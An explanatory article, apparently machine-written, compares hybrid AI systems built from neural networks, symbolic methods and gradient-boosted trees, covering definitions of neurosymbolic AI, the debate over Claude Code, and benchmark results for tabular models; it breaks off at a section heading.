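# Hybrid AI systems that combine deep learning with symbolic methods or gradient-boosted trees

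## The three kinds of method and the two claims made for joining them

A hybrid AI system combines a neural network with another kind of method. This is usually either a symbolic method, which works through explicit rules, logic or search, or a collection of decision trees, which sort the rows of a table by simple tests. Programmers have built hybrid systems to play chess, prove theorems, steer robots and win forecasting contests. Defenders of these systems make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the combination does better than its parts on certain tasks. The second is that machines cannot reach general intelligence without combining methods.

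### Neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.

Reading handwritten digits is the usual first exercise. The collection of images in NumPy's *Deep learning on MNIST*, a beginners' tutorial, has 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as a list of 784 numbers. François Chollet solves the problem with two layers in a textbook chapter, Deep Learning with Python's *Mathematical building blocks*. Suppose the first layer has 512 units. Then the whole calculation is:

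- first layer: h = max(0, W₁x + b₁), where x is the list of pixels, W₁ a grid of weights and b₁ a list of offsets;
- second layer: s = W₂h + b₂, which gives ten raw scores, one for each digit;
- conversion to probabilities: pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₀) + … + exp(s₉)), so that the ten results add up to 1.

For a hastily written seven, the output might be 0.93 for "7", 0.05 for "1", and 0.02 spread over the other eight digits.

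A training program sets the weights, and even this toy network has 407,050 adjustable numbers, which start out random. For each training image, the program computes a penalty that is large when the network gave the right digit a low probability (usually minus the logarithm of that probability). It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The penalty for the seven above is 0.07, but it would have been 3.0 if the network had given "7" a probability of only 0.05. After some tens of passes through the examples, the penalties are small and the network recognizes digits.

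A large language model, or LLM, is a much bigger neural network that developers train to predict text. It takes in a passage and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Because the right answer is whatever comes next, nobody has to label the examples, so developers can use enormous quantities of writing. They then usually train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs.

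The great strength of neural networks is that they learn from raw data. In the book's opening chapter, *What is deep learning*, Chollet considers writing rules to recognize handwritten digits instead, such as counting closed loops to tell a 6 from an 8. These rules work up to a point, but each new style of handwriting that breaks them requires another rule, which has to fit with all the earlier ones.

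The weakness shows when the data change. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a well-known example that goes back to experiments in the 1990s. A simple network learns to copy binary numbers from training examples that are all even, so the last digit is always 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but for 1111 it returns 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is "repeat the input", whereas the network has learned a narrower rule in which the last digit is always 0. The network is of an old design, and a current LLM copies such strings without trouble, so the example proves little about today's systems. But it illustrates a failure to generalise out of distribution, that is, on inputs unlike the training data.

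### Symbolic methods

A symbolic method is a program that works on explicit symbols by stated operations. The symbols may be logical statements, lines of code, positions in a game or steps in a proof. A rule system that derives a family relation from two facts looks like this:

```
Fact:        Ann is a parent of Ben.
Fact:        Ben is a parent of Carla.
Rule:        If X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z,
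             then X is a grandparent of Z.
Conclusion:  Ann is a grandparent of Carla.
```

The program searches for values of X, Y and Z that make both conditions true, finds Ann, Ben and Carla, and records the conclusion. It needs no training examples, and anyone can retrace its steps. If the facts and the rule are true, the conclusion is certain, for these three people or any others.

This exactness also holds at a scale no person could manage. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such solvers handle problems with millions of variables. Engineers use them to check computer chip designs.

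But this kind of program is brittle. If the second fact reads "Benjamin is a parent of Carla", nothing matches and the program derives nothing, although a child would guess the answer. Common sense is even harder to write down, as the history of Cyc suggests. Doug Lenat started this project in 1984 to put everyday knowledge into logical form, and it now holds more than 25 million axioms. Nicola Jones describes it in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). From the rules that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, Cyc can derive that seeing your child would make you smile. Both rules and the conclusion have exceptions.

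Purely logical systems fail almost completely on raw data. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Belle and Marcus (2026) use an image of this size in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* to illustrate why such systems do not scale to vision.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of tests. A lender might use the following one, in which the figures are invented:

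```
Are the applicant's debts above 40% of yearly income?
  Yes: any missed payment in the past two years?
         Yes: refuse           (31 of 100 such borrowers defaulted)
         No:  ask for a review (12 of 100)
  No:  less than one year in the current job?
         Yes: ask for a review (9 of 100)
         No:  approve          (3 of 100)
```

A person could have written this tree, but normally a program builds it from past loans. The program tries every possible cut-off in every column of the table and keeps the split that best separates repaid loans from unpaid ones. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups, and stops when the groups become too small or further splits no longer help.

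This suits tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns where the columns differ in meaning and units. Each test uses one column, so the tree never has to combine values in different units, such as euros and years. Only the order of the values matters, so counting income in thousands changes nothing. Columns that don't help the prediction mostly go unused.

A single tree makes crude predictions. Two applicants with debts of 39.9% and 40.1% of income land in different branches, and an applicant far richer than anyone in the records gets the same answer as the richest group in them. Trees also work poorly on pictures, since one pixel carries almost no information about which digit an image shows. Gradient boosting makes the predictions less crude, but doesn't solve the problem with pictures. It adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Gradient-boosted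 trees have been a standard first choice for tables for years, and hybrids that include trees usually use this kind.

### How interest in combinations returned

Symbolic methods came first. Chollet dates their dominance in AI from the 1950s to the late 1980s, when most experts expected that enough hand-written rules would produce human-level intelligence. Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher of the period, predicted in 1970 that it was three to eight years away. Symbolic AI peaked with the boom in expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules. Companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on them around 1985, but by the early 1990s they had proved costly to maintain and hard to extend. Machine learning, in which a program finds the rules from examples, took their place. In the early 2010s neural networks pulled far ahead on images and speech, and later on language. Interest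 in joining the two traditions, known as neurosymbolic AI, rose sharply from about 2021, according to a count of academic papers by Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland, reported in Scientific American.

### The practical claim

The practical claim is that a combination scores better than its parts on some tasks. People can test this modest claim one task at a time. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher in robotics and AI, gave Jones the example of answering questions about a scene of coloured objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao uses a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to work out the relations between them. By Mao's figures, a neural network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combination needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

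The practical claim is by now hard to deny for some tasks. Marra and colleagues, who work on neurosymbolic methods, observe that symbolic tools are already central to the development of the leading LLMs. Solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers help the models during use and supply correct answers for training. The same researchers warn that wrong or overly strict rules can make a system worse than it was without them, so each combination has to be tested to see whether it helps.

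### The necessity claim

The necessity claim is that general intelligence requires a combination. Its advocates nearly always mean a combination with symbolic methods; the case for trees is practical. Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary for progress" but not sufficient on its own. Their main reason is that reliable answers about the world require a world model, an internal account of what things exist and how they relate, and they think neurosymbolic methods can provide one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), disagrees. He told Jones that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

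The practical claim can be true even if the necessity claim is false. In Mao's results, the combination needed a tenth as many examples as the plain network, but both reached 99%.

The two claims also require different evidence. One fair comparison on one task is enough to establish the practical claim. The necessity claim is that no system anyone could ever build will have general intelligence without a symbolic part. No number of contest wins by hybrids can establish this, but one generally intelligent system made only of neural networks would refute it. Wins by plain networks in narrow contests would not.

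Many specialists lean towards giving symbolic methods a large role. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half and 38.2% said a quarter or less. Only about 260 of the 475 respondents, a little over 55%, took the questions on reasoning, and most of them work on the subject. Reasoning is also only one part of general intelligence, and the survey predates the advances of the past year and a half.

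### What general intelligence means

General intelligence here means the ability to handle new kinds of problem about as well as people do, across domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10% of a total score. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes another common definition from expert surveys, under which a system qualifies if it can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Chollet cares less about performance than about adaptation, and uses the word intelligence only for the ability to face something unknown and learn from it.

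More evidence about what machines can do does not resolve these differences. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), researchers in 2023 largely agreed on what one early LLM could do but still disputed whether it amounted to "sparks" of general intelligence. Companies also have their own definitions. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of general intelligence, based on their programming ability.

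The necessity claim depends heavily on which definition of general intelligence we choose. Marcus's 2020 argument was about what he called robust intelligence, the reliable and flexible use of knowledge that we expect of an ordinary adult, which he described as a less ambitious goal than general intelligence. His argument therefore applies to general intelligence only if general intelligence includes that kind of reliability. Under the definition above it does, at least up to the human standard, since people are not perfectly reliable either.

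The definition of general intelligence must also avoid specifying how the system works. If it included reasoning with explicit symbols inside the system, the necessity claim would be true by definition. A broad definition of "combination" causes a similar problem. Belle and Marcus count an LLM that writes and runs Python code as one form of neurosymbolic AI. By that standard, most of today's leading chatbots are already hybrids, and if one of them became generally intelligent, Sutton's side could not use it as a counterexample.

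## What counts as a hybrid system

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "neurosymbolic". The word "hybrid" is less contentious, since a network joined to boosted trees is a hybrid whatever we call the trees. In July 2025, 34 specialists spent a week at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, discussing how to combine deep learning with explicit stores of knowledge. The seminar's report, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, lists the questions still in dispute: whether the part that learns must be a neural network, whether the reasoning must be logical in the strict sense, how tightly the two must be coupled, and what a symbol is. Some specialists also ask whether LLMs are neurosymbolic by nature.

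### The strict definition

On the strict view, a neurosymbolic system integrates learning and logical reasoning in one formal model. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, put this view into mathematics. Their model has two ingredients. A logic function l takes a rule φ and a possible state of the world ω, and in the simplest case returns 1 if the rule holds in that state and 0 if it doesn't. A belief function b returns the weight that the system gives to that state, usually with the help of a neural network. The system then multiplies the two and adds up the results over all possible states:

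F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω)

(An integral replaces the sum when the states are continuous.)

One example is the rule that mathematicians are happy only if they have coffee or a publication. A neural network receives a camera image from the mathematics department and returns three probabilities. For illustration, suppose it returns 0.9 for "happy", 0.6 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "publication". The rule fails in only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false, where a mathematician is happy with neither coffee nor a publication. If the three are independent, that combination has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288, so the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.288 = 0.712.

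This construction is useful because 0.712 changes smoothly when the network's outputs change. If the designers know that the rule is always true, they can train the network to push this number towards 1, so that the logic shapes what the network learns. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an overview of the field, explains that symbols are discrete and that relations such as "implies" do not translate easily into the continuous quantities that neural networks work with.

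De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into their formula, and they report that the strict view dominates the field's journal and conference. But the formula does not draw a sharp boundary around hybrid systems. Its belief function need not be a neural network, and without one the formula describes an older family of methods that combine logic with probability. Two of the 26 systems compute the value of a rule with a neural network instead of by logic, and De Smet and De Raedt admit that this opens a debate about what makes a system "really symbolic".

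### The broad definition

On the broad view, a system is neurosymbolic if its neural and symbolic parts do something useful together. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* describes the field as bringing the two traditions together "for added value", where "symbolic" means based on the explicit manipulation of symbols. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" and include anything that combines, enhances or otherwise supports neural networks with reasoning mechanisms.

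Chollet has called it obvious that an LLM with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, by definitions that are "universally accepted". Marcus (2025) quotes the remark with approval in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. But the definitions are not universally accepted, since De Smet and De Raedt use a different one. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus more cautiously leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in just the same way as adding a SAT solver.

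### Kautz's six types

Other researchers sort systems by how the parts fit together. The best-known scheme comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented it in a lecture in 2020. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, restate its six types:

1. An ordinary neural network takes in symbols and puts out symbols. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues a text, fits here.
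2. A symbolic program is in charge and calls a neural network as a subroutine. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, searched through sequences of moves and used neural networks to choose which moves were worth searching.
3. A neural network and a symbolic program each do their own share of the work. NS-VQA, which answers questions about pictures, divides the work in the same way as Mao's system.
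4. Symbolic rules determine how a neural network is trained. LogiPT is an LLM whose developers trained it to imitate the steps of logic solvers.
5. The designers write the rules into the network's weights or into its training penalty. Logic Tensor Networks do this by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.
6. A symbolic reasoner works inside a neural network, fully integrated with it. Kautz knew of no system that achieved this.

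Scaraggi and colleagues describe the order of Kautz's list as one of increasing maturity. The order doesn't rank performance, since AlphaGo beat a Go grandmaster with a loose arrangement of neural and symbolic parts. The list also has a place for GPT-2, which Marcus gives as an example of a pure LLM with no direct use of symbol manipulation, so a place in it doesn't make a system a hybrid in any interesting sense. Other researchers have since proposed schemes with different criteria, and the field has not settled on one.

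Kautz's emphasis has moved towards tools. On his University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, Kautz describes the subject as giving LLMs the ability to use formal reasoning tools, and lists his 2025 article "Tools Are All You Need".

### Five hard cases

The strict definition excludes all five systems below. The broad definition includes some of them but is unclear about the rest.

In Program-Aided Language models (PAL), an LLM turns a question into a Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the LLM puts the result into ordinary language. PAL is neurosymbolic in the broad sense but not the strict one, because the LLM produces a single finished program and no step weighs possible states of the world against a rule. Logic-LM comes closer to the strict sense because an LLM translates the question into logical formulas and a solver reasons over them. But the solver receives only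 the formulas, without probabilities, so learning and logic remain separate.

The chess engine Stockfish searches a tree of legal moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. It has the same arrangement as AlphaGo and clearly meets the broad definition too. The strict formula does not describe it, because the formula sums over all states, while the search looks for the best move for one side and then the best reply for the other. De Smet and De Raedt note that even finding the single most likely state would need an extension of their formula.

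**A network trained on data made by a symbolic engine.** Once trained, LogiPT is only a neural network. Under the broad definition, it is neurosymbolic only if we count how a system was trained as well as what it contains. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) count both in a later survey, also called *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. By that standard, most leading LLMs qualify even with all their tools switched off, because their developers use solvers and proof checkers to produce training data. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, is easier to classify. A symbolic engine produced its training examples, and a symbolic engine also works alongside the LLM while it solves a problem.

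**A program that an LLM writes and that then runs without it** is ordinary software with no network in it, so neither definition covers it. The process that produced it may well be neurosymbolic in the broad sense. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, has LLMs propose programs, scores them with automatic tests, and has the LLMs improve the best ones. Marcus counts AlphaEvolve as neurosymbolic, which seems right on the broad view, but the label doesn't apply to a sorting routine that AlphaEvolve has found.

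Many competition entries average the predictions of a neural network and boosted trees. The strict definition excludes these systems because they don't use logic. Under the broad definition, they count as hybrids only if the trees are symbolic.

These cases show that whether a system counts as a hybrid can depend on the stage we consider. LogiPT has no symbolic part by the time anyone uses it, and the program from AlphaEvolve has no neural part. Suppose that developers train a network with the help of solvers, and that it then shows general intelligence with no symbolic part running. This would refute the strong necessity claim, that a generally intelligent system must contain symbolic machinery, but not the weaker claim that people need symbolic machinery to build one.

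### Are boosted trees symbolic?

Gradient-boosted trees are arguably symbolic, since each tree is a set of if-then rules. Scaraggi and colleagues list decision trees among the ways of representing knowledge, alongside logic and knowledge graphs (networks of facts about how things are related). However, Artur d'Avila Garcez, a leading figure in neurosymbolic research, classifies decision trees as machine learning in a talk included in Hitzler and colleagues' report.

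A person writes the rules of an expert system, but rules that a program fits to data can be just as symbolic. Inductive logic programming, a branch of symbolic AI, also produces rules from examples. The rule about grandparents, for instance, has the same meaning whether a person wrote it or a program found it.

A better objection concerns what we can do with the rules. A rule in a boosted model would look something like this (the figures are invented):

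```
If debts are above 38.5% of income
and the current job began less than 14 months ago,
add 0.04 to the risk score.
```

This rule is neither true nor false, because the 0.04 corrects errors left by the earlier trees, and later trees will correct it in turn. Unlike with the rule about grandparents, we can't combine it with another fact, such as one about job markets, to derive a new statement. The model makes its prediction by adding up hundreds of such corrections, a calculation much like a neural network's. A single small tree, such as one that ends in "refuse" or "approve", is closer to symbolic, because each branch makes sense on its own.

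Engineers can translate a boosted model into logic and use a solver to check, for example, that a higher income never raises the risk score. But they can do the same with small neural networks, so this doesn't make the trees symbolic. The most sensible label for a combination of trees and networks is "hybrid" but not "neurosymbolic". Its successes are evidence for the practical claim about combinations, but not for or against the claim that intelligence requires symbols.

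### Parts and tools

When an LLM calls Python, no definition of "symbolic" can settle whether the interpreter is part of the system or only a tool the system uses. Scientific American compares the arrangement to a person using a calculator to solve a maths puzzle. An accountant and a calculator together do work that neither could do as well alone, but we don't consider the calculator part of the accountant's mind.

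The calculator is a tool because the accountant can do most of the job without it, can replace it with another model, and chooses when to use it. None of this is true of the search in Stockfish, so the search is part of the system. Every move depends on it, and without it the program could only judge positions and not look ahead.

Python is much more like the calculator. An LLM can answer most questions without it, the same interpreter runs on millions of computers that have nothing to do with AI, and the LLM's output determines when to call it. But developers train their LLMs to make these calls and sell the LLM and the interpreter as a single product. Marcus stresses this in the 2025 essay, describing OpenAI as building the capacity in. The interpreter is part of the system if "the system" means the product, but a tool if it means the neural network.

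This hardly matters for the practical claim that a generally intelligent machine would do better with a calculator. The same is true of people, and almost no one denies it. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that arguments over which tradition is right are a distraction: "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." But it matters a great deal for the disputed necessity claim, that no neural network could have general intelligence by itself, however its developers trained it. The success of LLMs with Python supports the practical claim much more directly than the necessity claim.

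### The dispute over Claude Code

In April 2026 Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, applied the broad definition to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code sends a request to an LLM, carries out the actions that the output calls for, such as editing a file or running a test, and sends back the results, repeating this until the job is done. Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line core in the leaked source code, much of it one big if-then structure with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, all inside a deterministic loop, meaning one that follows fixed rules without randomness. Marcus thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised this at once. In a post on X, which traeai reproduces, Marcus added that the program has 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. Marcus concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because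 it is neurosymbolic.

The obvious objection is that nearly all software contains branches and loops. A travel website that passes customers' questions to a chatbot also checks their passwords with if-then rules, so the two together would be neurosymbolic. A commenter on Marcus's post pointed out that OpenAI screened the output of GPT-3, a model from 2020, by simple string matching, and Marcus himself suspects that GPT-4 had symbolic filters of some kind. If almost every product with an LLM in it qualifies, being neurosymbolic can't explain why the best ones are better than the rest. In a Hacker News discussion of the 2025 essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter had similarly complained that if giving an LLM access to Python is a win for Marcus's side, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

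Marcus's post also doesn't show that the symbolic code is what makes Claude Code good. Showing that would take two comparisons that the post doesn't include. One would run the same LLM in a very simple loop and measure how much worse it did. The other would keep the program fixed and swap in a weaker LLM.

I think the number of branches is the weakest part of the case and the tools are the strongest. Much of the code in a program like this handles things like permissions, error messages and lost connections, and this is no more reasoning than the code of an email program is. A compiler or test suite, however, reports exactly whether a piece of code runs and passes its tests, which the LLM can't reliably predict by itself. If symbolic methods explain part of Claude Code's success, I think these tools are the most likely reason.

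Marcus says the definition was always this broad and did not grow to fit the successes. A 2018 paper of his, quoted in the 2025 essay, called deep learning "one tool among many", a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and gave equations and lines of computer code as examples of symbols. He also argues that prominent opponents rejected even this modest idea. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus answers that a code interpreter is literally a program inside. The essay also cites Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which did far better on a very hard exam when it could use tools.

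I think the first reply shows that Marcus has been consistent, but it doesn't answer the objection that his definition is too weak, because a definition's age doesn't make it stronger. The reply to Hinton is less convincing. Hinton seems to have been objecting to programs in which people write down what they know about a subject, and Python contains no knowledge of geometry or crosswords. When an LLM uses Python to solve a geometry problem, it writes the program itself, using a skill it learned from training data.

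In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus praises an experiment in which a hybrid was nearly a hundred times as energy-efficient as its rival, but points out that its designers built it for one purpose. He wants a general system that can work out for itself what each situation requires. This is a much more demanding standard than having a symbolic part somewhere. An LLM that writes a new Python program for each problem comes closer to meeting it than 486 hand-arranged branches do, though the network also does the most work in that case.

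## Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks on tabular data

Decision trees and neural networks compete most directly on tabular data, the rows and columns in which banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their information. For years boosted trees made better predictions from such data, which was the main reason to combine them with neural networks. By 2026 this had largely reversed. On tables of up to about 100,000 rows, the most accurate single models are now neural networks, though trees can still make predictions with far less computation.

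### How boosting works

The statistician Jerome Friedman published gradient boosting in 2001. It adds one small tree at a time, by the formula

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν·h_m(x)

Here F_{m−1}(x) is the earlier trees' prediction for row x, and h_m(x) is the new tree's output. The learning rate ν, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the new tree's contribution. The program fits each new tree to the errors the earlier trees left.

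Suppose a table lists four flats with their floor areas and their monthly rents in hundreds of euros. The program starts by predicting the average rent, 16, for every flat. It then subtracts this from the true rents to get the errors, or residuals. A tree with a single split separates the small flats from the large ones and predicts the average residual on each side, −5 and +5. With ν = 0.1, the program adds a tenth of that:

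| Floor area | True rent | First prediction | Residual | Tree's output | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m² | 10 | 16 | −6 | −5 | 15.5 |
| 40 m² | 12 | 16 | −4 | −5 | 15.5 |
| 70 m² | 20 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 16.5 |
| 80 m² | 22 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 16.5 |

In the second round the residuals are −5.5, −3.5, 3.5 and 5.5, the tree's outputs are −4.5 and +4.5, and the predictions move to 15.05 and 16.95. With ν = 1, the first tree would have moved them to 11 and 21. Smaller steps leave later trees more room to correct earlier ones. After thirteen rounds, splitting off only the cheapest or the most expensive flat reduces the errors more than splitting the four flats into two pairs, so the fourteenth tree makes a different split and the model begins to predict different rents for the flats that rent for 10 and 12.

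The trees in real models have several splits each. With too many trees, a model starts to fit chance patterns in the training rows, so developers usually hold some rows back and stop adding trees when the predictions for those rows no longer improve.

The same procedure works for any penalty that changes smoothly with the prediction. The program calculates the slope (the gradient) of the penalty for each row, then fits the new tree to these slopes with their signs reversed. If the penalty is half the squared error, the reversed slope is the residual. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will default, it is the true answer (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.

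XGBoost, which Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, also uses the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. Let G be the sum of the slopes for the rows in one leaf, meaning an end point of the tree, and H the sum of their second derivatives. The leaf's output is

w = −G / (H + λ)

and the value of splitting a leaf into a left and a right part is

½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

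The setting λ pulls outputs towards zero, most strongly in leaves with few rows. The setting γ penalises each extra leaf, which discourages large trees. In the example every second derivative is 1, so with λ = 1 the output for the small flats is about −3.3 (−10/3) instead of −5. The split's gain is 33.3 before subtracting γ, so the program rejects the split if γ is higher than 33.3.

Microsoft's engineers designed LightGBM mainly for speed. The program groups the values of each column into at most 255 bins and tries only the borders between bins as cut-offs, an option that XGBoost now has too. It also splits whichever leaf gives the largest reduction in error when split, so a tree can grow deep on one side and stay shallow on the other.

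CatBoost, from the Russian company Yandex, differs most in how it handles categories, such as the town where a flat is. It puts the rows in a random order and replaces each row's town with the average rent for that town in the rows before it. If the average included the row itself, a town with only one flat in the table would have an average equal to the rent that the model is supposed to predict. Its trees also apply the same test to every branch at a given depth, which makes predictions very fast.

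### Why trees suited tables

In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux investigated why tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data. They collected 45 datasets, mostly with around 10,000 rows, altered them in controlled ways and measured which models performed worse after the changes.

In one alteration, the researchers smoothed the target, the value to predict, by replacing each training value with a weighted average of the values for similar rows. The trees lost a good deal of accuracy and the networks very little, which suggests that the networks had not been fitting the target's irregular details. Targets in tables often jump, for instance when a discount starts at age 65. A tree can reproduce a jump with one split, while a network usually learns the broad trend first and is slow to learn a sharp step.

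Useless columns also hurt networks more than trees. In experiments, removing the least informative columns narrowed the gap between trees and networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. Trees mostly ignore such columns because a column of noise rarely offers the best split. A network starts with random weights on every column and has to learn from limited data which columns to ignore.

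In the most telling test, the researchers rotated the data, replacing the columns with mixtures of them, such as 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income, that kept the distances between rows the same and lost no information. Plain networks did about as well as before, but the trees did so much worse that the networks outperformed them. Marton (2026) suggests in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that splits on single columns suit tables because a column often has its own direct relationship to the target, as missed payments do to default. Rotation mixes such columns with others, so the trees can no longer split on them individually.

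A tree tests one column at a time, which is a weakness when a pattern involves two. For example, a lender might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, while the table lists debts and income separately. If debts are plotted against income, the boundary between refusal and approval is a sloping line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of many small splits.

### How networks caught up

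Ordinary networks improved first. RealMLP is a plain layered network with carefully chosen default settings. TabM acts like a group of networks that share most of their weights, and averages their predictions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) extended TabM in *LoMETab* and compared the result with boosted trees and other networks on 37 datasets. Their model had the best average rank, 2.1, ahead of TabM at 2.3 and the boosted trees. But they warn that the leading methods are too close for these ranks to establish a clear winner.

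The larger change came from tabular foundation models, neural networks that predict on a new table without any training on it. The best-known series is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its developers pretrain it on millions of synthetic tables, each with its own random rule connecting some columns to a target. A program generates rows from the rule and hides the target in some of them. The network uses the other rows to predict the hidden targets, under the same penalty as the network for handwritten digits.

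The best strategy in this game is to consider every rule r that could have produced the visible rows D and weight its prediction by how probable the rule is:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, r) × p(r | D)

This sum covers too many possible rules to compute directly, so training pushes the network's output towards the result instead.

To predict on a real table, the user feeds in all the training rows with their answers, together with the new row. The network compares the rows and columns in one pass without changing its weights. For a yes-or-no question, TabPFN-3.5 gives each training row a share of influence and adds up the shares for each answer. In an invented example, a loan applicant most resembles four past borrowers, whose shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first and third defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 0.6. With a real table, the network spreads the shares over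 many more rows. For amounts such as rents, it produces probabilities for a fixed series of ranges. By default, the program repeats the prediction on eight shuffled versions of the table and combines the results.

Grinsztajn has since helped develop TabPFN, whose newest version has some of the advantages of trees built in. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the network receives each value's rank within its column as well as the value itself. Replacing incomes with their logarithms does not change their ranks, just as it does not change how a tree splits the data. The network also receives sines and cosines of each value, which make small differences easier to detect.

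### The TabArena ranking

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, because most of the others were duplicates, did not represent a real prediction task, or had other defects. They compared 16 models, trying up to 200 random settings for most of them in addition to the default. For each setting, they trained the model eight times, each time holding back a different eighth of the rows. In total, they trained about 25 million models.

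They scored the results with Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning 10 comparisons out of 11. CatBoost came first when they chose only the best setting for each model. When they averaged several settings of the same model, TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP all overtook it, so whether trees or networks did better depended partly on how much computing power the user had. The neural network TabPFNv2 led by a wide margin on the 33 datasets within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 columns.

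By September 2026 the gap had become very large. The results below are from Prior Labs. "Tuned" means the benchmark averaged several settings of the model, and the times are medians for 1,000 rows.

| Model | Kind | Elo, all 51 tables | Elo, 15 tables with 10,000–100,000 rows | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1866 | 2293 | 1.8 s | 0.44 s |
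| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 1565 | 1689 | 0.7 s | 0.13 s |
| RealMLP, tuned | ordinary network | 1474 | 1608 | 2,951 s | 12 s |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1404 | 1572 | 417 s | 2.6 s |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1394 | 1600 | 1,346 s | 0.34 s |
| CatBoost, default | boosted trees | 1355 | 1572 | 5.9 s | 0.02 s |
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1352 | 1534 | 693 s | 1.7 s |

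TabPFN-3.5's 462-point lead over tuned LightGBM corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. On the 15 larger tables, it leads tuned CatBoost by nearly 700 points, which corresponds to winning about 98%. Trees therefore do not regain the lead as tables grow from 10,000 to 100,000 rows, although people often expect them to in that range.

Elo counts wins but ignores their size. A more practical measure is how much lower the best model's error is than a given model's on each table. On average, the best model's error is 16.4% lower than tuned LightGBM's and 7.0% lower than TabPFN-3.5's. These gaps are meaningful, but many businesses would gain more from adding a more informative column to their data.

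Prior Labs sells access to its models, so an outside check is useful. Kalelioğlu (2026), in *Tabular Models Benchmark*, ran 13 models on 19 datasets of 435 to 48,800 rows. Six foundation models had Elo ratings from 1022 to 1503, far above LightGBM (673), CatBoost (660) and XGBoost (527). TabPFN-3.5 came third, behind LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, so the evidence that it ranks first among foundation models is weaker than the evidence that these models outperform trees. The benchmark is small, and XGBoost ranked below a simple linear model, which suggests that the tree models were not tuned much.

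### A near tie on 3,030 datasets

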